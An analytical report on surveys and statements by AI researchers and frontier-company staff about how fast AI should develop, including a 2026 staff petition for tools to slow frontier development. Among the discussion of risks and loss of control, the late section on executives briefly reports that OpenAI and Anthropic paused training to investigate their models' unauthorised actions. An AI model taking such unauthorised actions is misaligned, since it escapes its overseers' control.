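Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher believes. He liked some of the questions but thought the survey focused on how much to worry when it should have encouraged careful analysis of each risk.

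This objection mostly doesn't apply to the question about pace, which doesn't mention extinction or assume that such a machine will exist, and offers "faster" and "slower" on equal terms. But the surrounding questions could have influenced the answers. Every respondent also received a question that gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and according to AI Impacts, extinction first came up on the third page. Anyone who reached the question about pace after that had recently been thinking about extinction, which may have made slower progress more attractive. We can't measure this effect from the published results, because they don't compare people who saw the questions in different orders.

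Dietterich also clearly refused because of his opinion about the subject, which is how non-response bias arises. But his refusal doesn't show what he thinks about pace. A person can object to talk of doom and still want AI to slow down because of discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it emphasised speculation about extinction without describing how it would happen, and that such speculation distracts from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. The team also asked about more familiar dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, and half of the respondents considered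 these before they saw any mention of extinction.

Mitchell criticised the choice of venues, which left out people who had published only at the main AI ethics conferences, such as FAccT and AIES. Including them might have raised the share preferring slower progress, since many of them study the harm that AI already does, but nobody has measured this. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to respond because they have less email to deal with, which is consistent with the lower response rate among highly cited researchers. Seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, but there is no such comparison for their views on pace.

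Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. AI Impacts replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey went to the respondents. The wording is public, so readers can judge it for themselves. A funder who hoped for alarming results would probably not have benefited from a question on which more people chose "faster" than "slower".

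Another objection is that AI researchers can't reliably predict the future, which is a strong argument against the survey's forecasts. Grace and colleagues say that experts often forecast badly and that changes in wording can move the answers by decades. AI Impacts argues that it is still worth asking for guesses because policymakers have to act on somebody's guesses anyway.

The objection matters less for the question about pace, because someone can be mistaken about the consequences of faster AI development and still want it. Anyone using the survey to find out what researchers prefer needs honest answers, not accurate predictions. The objection applies again when someone argues that governments should slow AI down, or speed it up, because that is what the experts chose.

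### Three years later

The answers date from October 2023, and more than half of the five years the question covered have passed. Respondents had not seen the models of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face or company leaders calling for slower development, so the figures are not a reliable guide to what AI researchers want now.

In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer. Support for giving safety research a higher priority rose by only two percentage points over the same period. Researchers' preferences may therefore be steadier than their forecasts, but one comparison over such a short period is weak evidence.

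The "current speed" answer is the hardest to interpret today, because the 26.9% who chose it were endorsing the speed of 2023. If Amodei is right that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, a researcher who still wants the 2023 speed would now have to answer "slower". Support for slowing down could therefore rise considerably in a new survey without anyone changing their mind about the ideal speed. But researchers may instead have become used to the faster pace and would choose "current speed" again, and the 2023 data can't show which is true.

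AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Its *FAQ* of October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon", and the posts listed on the AI Impacts blog don't include them. If the survey repeated the question about pace, its results would allow the first direct comparison over time, but they would also predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 survey of published AI researchers on how fast they would like AI to progress, although one may exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and successful forecasters. The questions from 20 April to 11 May 2026 covered timelines for rapid AI progress, AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and its effects on people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful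 relationships. An expert who predicts rapid progress may welcome it or dread it, so these forecasts don't show what pace the experts want.

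## Surveys of researchers about risk, safety research and regulation

Most surveys of AI researchers ask about AI's dangers and benefits, or about regulation, and not about how fast AI should advance. A few contain enough information to compare researchers' level of worry with the pace they want, and in those surveys worry is a poor guide to how many want AI to slow down or speed up.

### The University College London survey

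The largest of these surveys, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), did include a statement about pace. The team, at University College London (UCL), collected 165,226 names from AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team kept only completed surveys with recorded consent, which left 4,260.

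The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts gives 4% for the same survey, which matches the share of invited people whose answers the team analysed. Both rates are well below the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in its 2023 survey, perhaps partly because UCL did not pay participants. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply, so non-response bias is at least as serious a concern as in the 2023 survey.

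Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. They worked in 92 countries, although the survey was available only in English. The sample is also broader than AI Impacts' sample, which was drawn from leading conferences, because it includes scientists from other fields who apply AI to their own problems and social scientists who study its effects.

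Four in ten respondents disagreed with the statement that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The rest, about three in ten, did neither.

Researchers with the same opinions could have produced both this result and the 2023 survey's, even though slightly more researchers in 2023 preferred faster progress than slower. A researcher who is happy with the current speed would disagree with the UCL statement, and so might one who wants AI to go somewhat faster but not regardless of the consequences. In 2023, 15.6% wanted progress to be much faster and 38.4% wanted it to be at least somewhat faster. The 29% who agreed with the UCL statement fall between these figures. The UCL statement also lacked the instruction to assume that all projects would change speed equally, so some people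 may have agreed with it because they feared losing to a rival.

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Tech Brew reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. The 87% therefore includes many people who were not especially optimistic.

These answers were only loosely connected to the ones about pace. Although 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks, only 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, so at least a quarter of all respondents were optimists who did not endorse maximum speed. Similarly, about 40% rejected maximum speed, but only 9% thought the risks were greater than the benefits, so at least roughly three in ten rejected it without thinking the risks were greater.

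### Why few researchers named extinction as their main worry

The UCL survey's most noticed result came from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

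Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote up the result as *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and said in the headline that the survey suggests they are not. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because respondents could give only one answer. If all of them had considered extinction the second most worrying thing about AI, existential risk would have scored zero.

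A question about top worries can greatly understate a concern. In the same survey, 77% of respondents chose misinformation and fake news from a list on which they could tick as many harms as they liked, but fewer than 9% named misinformation in answer to the open question. Ticking a harm takes less conviction than naming it unprompted, but the lower figure doesn't mean that the more than 90% who didn't name misinformation were unconcerned about it.

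A researcher's top worry also differs from her estimate of how likely each risk is. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and is certain that it will fill the next election campaign with fake videos, might well name the videos as her main worry because she expects to see them within months and can picture the damage.

Her 5% matches the median estimate for extinction or something similarly bad in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. This figure is a probability, while UCL's 3.4% is a share of people, so both can be accurate, although people sometimes treat them as rival answers to one question. Researchers may rarely have extinction foremost in mind and still give it a disturbing probability when asked.

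O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. But an open question about worries is no substitute, because researchers answering it did not have to say how likely or how serious any danger was.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew its categories. The team put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category with 1.0% of answers, although AI Impacts treats permanent disempowerment as comparable to extinction in its question. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI, and 1.6% about unspecified safety fears. The five categories add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers appear in more than one. Grouping the categories about how people use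 AI in a similar way gives nearly 25%. On any of these counts, a minority mainly worried about powerful AI escaping control, but 3.4% is close to the lowest figure the data can support.

None of this helps show how many researchers want faster AI. The 3.4% amounts to about 126 people, while roughly 1,700 respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Even if all 126 were in that group, they would make up only about 7% of it. The rest had a different main worry or gave none. Someone who fears mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies has a reason to want more time, even if they never think about extinction.

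The number of people who named speed is also a poor measure of support for a slowdown. Only 1.6% of the answers were about the speed of development and 1.0% were about progress stalling, but about 70% of respondents took a side on pace when asked about it directly.

### Why concern doesn't always mean wanting a slowdown

Worry about AI also doesn't reliably mean that a researcher wants slower progress. In the 2023 survey, twice as many researchers wanted safety research to get more priority as wanted slower progress. Other surveys show why some researchers worry about AI without wanting it to slow down.

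Many AI scientists expect both great harm and great benefit. Luye Bao and colleagues (2025), in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results:

| Attitude | Share of AI scientists |
|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% |
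| Positive | 20.6% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% |

"Ambivalent" here means that a person sees high risks and high benefits. Such a person could want AI to slow down so that people can deal with the risks, or to continue because delay postpones the benefits. The share of scientists who want slower progress would be 9.5% if it included only the sceptical group, and 50.4% if it also included all the ambivalent scientists. The attitudes alone are not enough to choose between these figures. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of how researchers survey people about AI, makes the related point that people may express concern or excitement without necessarily thinking that the benefits outweigh their concerns.

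The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. AGI is usually understood as AI that can match or exceed humans at most tasks.

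The 77% figure does not measure support for slowing down, because both options describe what researchers should aim for, and a person could want to pursue either one quickly or slowly. Also, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People who expect those methods to fall short have less reason to want work on them slowed out of fear of AGI.

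In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field came closer to asking about pace. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Field asked when "we should build AGI" and offered four answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

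In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve researchers' attention and still be smaller than people generally claim. The 77% figure alone would make those who held both views seem more alarmed than they were.

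Field also asked whether safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", and 17% agreed. Because the statement combines two claims, someone who believes that safety work slows progress but is worth the delay would have to disagree or choose a neutral answer. The result therefore shows that few respondents agreed with both claims, but not how many thought safety work slows progress.

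People in Field's survey who took the risks more seriously tended to want AGI later, and Field describes this as one of the strongest correlations in the data. For example, those who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted it mostly disagreed. If a researcher is very worried about losing control of AI, that is some evidence that they want to slow down, but we can't infer how many researchers want slower progress from how many are worried. Field's sample was also small, and most of its safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge where Field was doing the project.

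The UCL survey found the opposite pattern when comparing groups. Half of its respondents thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who rejected inevitability to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Those who worried about extinction may not have been the ones who wanted speed, since about 95% of the group named a different main worry.

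Believing that AGI is coming may make everything about AI seem more important, including its dangers and rewards. A person who doubts that AGI is possible has less reason to fear it or to hurry. In the UCL survey, 10% of people with such doubts named hype as a worry, compared with 2% of those who thought AGI was inevitable.

Researchers can also want precautions without wanting anyone to stop. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), about 250 AI researchers rated policies for AI systems that might have subjective experience. Positive averages meant agreement and negative ones meant disagreement:

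| Policy for AI systems with subjective experience | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | +0.79 |
| Developers should actively try to build them | +0.06 |
| Governments should pass regulation now | −0.09 |
| Developers should never build them | −0.70 |
| Governments should ban them | −0.91 |
| Governments should do nothing, now or in the future | −1.17 |

The researchers rejected permanent inaction even more firmly than a ban. These answers concern one hypothetical kind of AI, so they may not apply to the chatbots and agents that frontier AI companies sell. They do show that the same researchers can support safeguards and oppose stopping.

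### Stricter regulation and slower development

Many proposals for a slowdown depend on regulation, but most regulation has nothing to do with limiting the speed of AI research.

Between August and October 2024, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew found them among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences covering subjects such as business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. This range partly avoids Margaret Mitchell's objection to AI Impacts' list of venues, but some of Pew's experts may study AI policy and never have built a model. Pew did not weight the responses and says they represent only the people who answered.

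Of these experts, 56% were more worried that the US government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. Another 21% were unsure, so fewer than a quarter were more worried about too much regulation. This is strong evidence that the respondents wanted more regulation than they expected to get.

Pew's result is weak evidence that respondents wanted slower AI development, because the question covers both laws that would slow it and laws that might not. Their most common concerns included inaccurate information, which 70% were extremely or very concerned about, and the use of AI to impersonate people. A law requiring companies to label artificial videos might reduce both problems without delaying new models. A requirement to pass an outside safety test before training could continue would slow development considerably.

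The experts' answers are also hard to treat as opposition to AI, because many were optimistic about it. In the same survey, Pew Research Center found that 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years and 15% expected a negative one. At least 12% must therefore have expected a positive effect while worrying that regulation would be too weak, and the real figure is probably much higher. Only 20% thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans, while 46% thought it unlikely.

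A survey question about regulation can explicitly mention slowing AI development. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 66% of the British public supported close regulation of AI firms "even if it slows down development and innovation". Someone who agrees with that accepts a possible delay in exchange for regulation, though they may not want the delay for its own sake. The poll doesn't cover researchers, but asking them the same question would be far more informative about their views on pace than asking whether regulation goes far enough.

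Even researchers who want AI to slow down may doubt that anyone would manage it well. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, the policy section of the Pew report, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. One expert at a non-profit organisation wanted only limited regulation, for fear of being left behind, but also called the absence of guardrails "wild", which makes it difficult to place that person on either side of the argument about pace.

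In the UCL survey, two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. If governments made this a law, companies might delay releases to avoid being sued, but they might also buy insurance and release their systems as planned. A majority of respondents also thought that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

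Most UCL respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, although the survey did not define the term. This could make it harder to slow AI down, because regulators would have to track many more developers if anyone could download and improve an advanced model than if a handful of companies controlled the best systems. A researcher who strongly distrusts large AI companies may therefore support a policy that works against a slowdown.

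### Differences between university and company researchers

Researchers in universities and companies disagree most about whether companies deserve trust. The gap is much smaller on most other questions.

| Opinion | Universities | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 55% | 63% | Pew Research Center |
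| AI companies should need explicit permission to train on text or images | 47% | 43% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Main worry is the effect on jobs | 7% | 9% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Main worry is hype | 4% | 7% | O'Donovan and colleagues |

The 21-point gap in confidence may exist because company researchers have seen careful work that outsiders never hear about. They may also be reluctant to criticise the industry that pays them, and people who distrust technology companies are less likely to take jobs there. Pew's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, nearly four in ten company experts had little or no confidence in companies' conduct. One of them told Pew's interviewers that responsibility did not weigh as heavily as it should in decisions about what to pursue and "how quickly they're going to release something".

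In the UCL survey, people at firms were more likely than university researchers to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. But Karanam reports that the share who named existential risk as their own main worry, 3%, was similar in academia and industry. People at firms were also more likely to worry about hype, which is a little surprising, because their employers produce much of it. People who sell AI may hear more exaggerated claims about it from customers and managers.

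These differences are weak evidence of which group would prefer slower progress. Someone who trusts companies might see less need for a slowdown, or might trust them to carry one out. O'Donovan and colleagues break down the answers about developing AI as quickly as possible by belief in AGI, not by employer, so their paper doesn't show how the groups compare on that question.

Field broke down answers about the timing of AGI by type of job. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided, with 36% preferring rapid development. However, Field's percentages for each type of job fit a total of 86 people rather than the full 111. That would mean only 14 people in industry and eight in AI safety, so the 36% would be five people. If two of them had answered differently, the figure would have fallen to 21%.

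The same 14 people were the most inclined to say that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the least inclined to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time. With so few respondents, this pattern may be due to chance. If a larger survey found it too, that would suggest that industry researchers can value safety work for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, such as making products reliable.

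A more basic problem is that none of these figures covers frontier AI companies separately. Pew's "private companies or businesses" could include a bank, a hospital software firm or a start-up with three employees, and UCL's industry respondents are just as varied. Slower progress at OpenAI would affect the job of someone who trains its next model very differently from that of an engineer who uses AI to detect credit card fraud.

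*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts on AI risk, counts employees of frontier AI companies separately. It included nine of them, about 4% of the participants whose type of employer is known, compared with 102 people at universities. The study selected participants for their experience with AI risk, and nearly all had worked on it for at least two years. Nine such specialists can't represent the tens of thousands of people at the leading companies, most of whom don't work on AI risk.

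## What staff at frontier AI companies have said

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey asking staff at frontier AI companies whether AI development should slow down. A search found no such poll by a news organisation, a research group or the companies themselves, and none on Blind, an app where employees discuss their employers anonymously. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a LessWrong proposal for a collective walkout, included a plan to survey researchers about more than their beliefs about risk. No results seem to have followed.

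The available evidence consists of a petition, comments that some signers attached to it, a few resignations, and interviews that employees gave to reporters, mostly anonymously. It shows that some staff are very worried about the pace of AI, but not how common that worry is.

### Two small studies that included company staff

In 2023, GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, invited 92 experts to take a survey. The 51 who responded included some who worked at frontier AI companies. GovAI's *New Survey* reports that they rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, a category that covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how companies might halt dangerous work together, reports that 93% of respondents agreed that these companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

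The GovAI statement is easy to agree with because each person can decide what "sufficiently dangerous" means. OpenAI has made a similar commitment in its safety policy, to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. Nolan reported that after the break-in at Hugging Face, several outside experts thought OpenAI might have reached that level, and that OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. Someone who agreed with the GovAI statement in 2023 could have taken either side of that dispute three years later.

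The closest thing to a recent staff study is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 people invited. Seven of the interviewees were researchers at frontier AI companies and four had left such companies. The team found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations, and most of the rest through papers and workshops on related subjects, so the sample leaned towards people who had already thought about AI systems that improve themselves.

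Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The published results cover "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments, but not how fast participants wanted AI to develop. Participants disagreed about red lines, although almost all favoured more transparency. One researcher at a frontier AI company feared that a fixed threshold could mean "banning future progress" over a capability that later proved unimportant. Another thought compliance would be extremely hard to verify. So some company researchers who took the risk seriously still disliked one of the main ways of acting on it.

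In the interviews, company researchers told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If this is typical, company staff have less reason than academics to hide worries about self-improving AI, and a few may even exaggerate them to fit in. Some participants pointed out that people who strongly believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies, so the two groups may have differed before their employers influenced them.

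### The request in the July 2026 statement

In the staff statement of 28 July 2026, the signers wrote that AI could help create a much better future. They also wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

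Their one request, in the text thezvi reprints, was for the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means controlling the speed of frontier development on purpose, including being able to slow it.

The signers did not define the tools. According to Nolan, the companies want a neutral way to verify a slowdown and to hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. That could include inspections of the data centres where companies train models, or an agreement about who has the authority to order a slowdown. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, signed but commented that people would need "much more clarity" about what the ability to pace AI meant.

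The signers did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and that "they don't want a pause". His account is second-hand but fits most of what the signers wrote in public, although some clearly wanted more than the statement requested.

The organisers verified signers by email and let them withhold their names. They seem to have been relaxed about how names appeared. Roon, a well-known pseudonymous poster at OpenAI, claims to have signed with a real name but says the organisers decided "roon" would be cooler.

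At launch the statement had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier*, the copy of the list saved that day, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 came from smaller companies, such as Thinking Machines and Mistral, or from very large ones with about one signer each, such as Microsoft and Amazon. thezvi noted that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, was missing. The total reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison mentioned it on his blog, so most of that summer's signers had signed before the statement was public.

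### What share of staff signed

On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at three companies by the companies' LinkedIn headcounts. thezvi quotes the results:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

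Even if everyone who signed between the launch and 2 August worked at one of these three companies, the combined share would be below 5%.

The figure for Google is the least reliable, because the list gives signers' employer as Google and some of them don't work at Google DeepMind. One is a security officer for media and entertainment customers at Google Cloud. Google as a whole had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Lee (2026), and its signers are about 0.1% of that number. The right denominator is somewhere between DeepMind's headcount and Google's, because some Google staff outside DeepMind are in a position to know about frontier AI, but certainly not all 187,000 are. LinkedIn counts are also imprecise, since some people leave old jobs on their profiles and others have no profile.

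The percentage of all staff who signed also doesn't show what percentage of researchers signed. If a quarter of Anthropic's staff did research and nine in ten of its signers were researchers, about 35% of its researchers would have signed, compared with 9.8% of all staff. These proportions are hypothetical because the job titles on the list are too vague to calculate the real ones. But thezvi observes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed and that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff.

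These percentages understate how many staff support the request, because some who agree with it will have been too busy or nervous to sign, and others who would agree won't have heard of it. Aidan Clark of OpenAI wrote in September that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article that draws on Reuters. His name is not on the launch-day list, though he may have signed anonymously or later. If he didn't, he is an example of someone the signing rate misses.

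Some people, such as Jeremy Hadfield, signed without believing that the pace was dangerous yet, so the share of Anthropic staff who want AI to slow down now could be much lower than the 9.8% who signed. It could also be higher.

A September poll of more than 1,300 US voters found 68% in favour of pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence and 25% against, Common Dreams reported. About as many people signed the staff statement, but it is far less informative than a poll of that size would have been, because we don't know how many of their colleagues would have said no.

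### What the commenters wanted

Seventy signers added a public comment, and the launch-day copy preserves all of them. Sorted by what each writer wants to happen to the pace of AI, they look like this:

| What the comment asks for | Comments |
|---|---|
| A slowdown soon, or more time because AI is already moving too fast | 8 |
| Tools or an option to slow down, without a call to use them now | 17 |
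| The same, but with conditions or serious reservations | 8 |
| Something else, or no clear view on pace | 37 |

Many of these comments are only a sentence or two long, and someone else could reasonably put several of them in a different row. But no plausible sorting would put most of the comments in the first row.

The eight who wanted to slow down soon include people from each of the four companies with the most signers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, hoped coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies realised that the others also wanted to slow down. None of the 70 commenters clearly asked for their own company to slow down alone.

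The people who wanted the option to slow down differed in how soon they expected to need it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic and has done as much as almost anyone to speed AI up, was less certain. Joseph wrote that models were doing more of the team's work every month and had significantly increased its rate of progress, but didn't know whether or where this would level off. To Joseph, it seemed prudent to be able to slow down in case the progress became dangerous.

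The comments with conditions are the most useful for predicting what would happen if governments tried to build these tools. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors continued. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules limited to public models would push the most advanced work out of public view and might "slow access without slowing the frontier". Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme", and thought the world might never need it but should design it before a crisis. A particular treaty could satisfy one of these people but not another. For example, Moore would presumably reject an agreement without China, while Drago might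 reject one that gave a single international body control over training.

More than half of the comments don't give a clear view on pace. Teddy Lee's whole comment, for example, was "Seat belts and speed limits save lives". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, which might or might not slow development. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it, but didn't say what the companies should do.

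The signers who commented are also not typical of all signers. Meta's 62 signers wrote 14 comments, while Anthropic's 533 wrote 22, so signers at Meta were more than five times as likely to comment. Perhaps Meta's signers felt a greater need to explain themselves.

Signers have expressed a similar range of views elsewhere. Roon would press a magic button to slow AI capabilities worldwide today, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Vie McCoy, another signer at OpenAI, opposes stopping and assured "accelerationist followers" that the pause would not last forever. McCoy still thought coordination could reduce unlikely but terrible risks. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but considered it negligent to have no plan.

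### Signing a statement that the boss supports

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed this petition on the day it appeared, whereas staff petitions often ask for something the employer doesn't want to do. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

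Google and Meta were less supportive. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta declined to comment to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The same day, Mark Zuckerberg said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

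A signature from Meta is probably better evidence of strong personal conviction than one from Anthropic, because an engineer who signed at Meta was disagreeing with Zuckerberg, whereas one at Anthropic was agreeing with the chief executive. Meta's chief scientist had also signed, however.

An employer's approval may affect how many of its staff sign a petition. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI circulated "We Will Not Be Divided", a petition opposing the US government's attempt to force Anthropic to supply AI to the military. Lee counted 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI at an early stage. The July statement launched with 191 signers from Google and 330 from OpenAI, about seven times as many from OpenAI as in Lee's count. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI's endorsement had made signing easier. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the February petition concerned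 a different subject, was open to former employees, and may have gained many more names after Lee's count.

Any pressure to sign must also have been limited, because about nine in ten Anthropic staff did not sign the statement even though their chief executive had. Corporate endorsement doesn't explain why the signing rate was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, since both companies endorsed the text. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so it may attract people who already agree with the statement. Amodei also signed personally and Altman did not, which may have influenced staff more than the companies' endorsements did.

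OpenAI's role in drafting the statement matters more because the statement doesn't ask OpenAI to stop training its next model. Companies can easily endorse a request that someone else develop tools for possible later use. A request to stop training would have been much harder for both OpenAI and its staff to support. It would probably have had fewer signers, but each signature would have been stronger evidence of what the signer wanted.

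Unlike most staff, executives have some power to slow their companies down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answer that a company that stopped alone would lose ground to its rivals. Whether or not that is a good answer, executives' decisions are stronger evidence of what they want than their signatures are. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training to investigate their models' unauthorised actions. On 28 August, a month after endorsing the statement, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one.

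### Resignations and warnings in the autumn

Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

Several colleagues agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who gave the above-10% estimate of extinction risk in a reply to Coxon, added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people with the most information are also the most worried. But Marks was giving an impression, not a count, and senior staff at Anthropic may be more worried simply because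 the company's founders and early recruits already had those concerns when they arrived.

Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the typical researcher gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI with disastrous results. Hubinger's estimate implies considerably more alarm, because it covers only the next decade and only the death of every human. Neither estimate shows how fast whoever gave it wants AI to develop.

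David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke publicly in September about the pace of AI, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Business Times, 2026).

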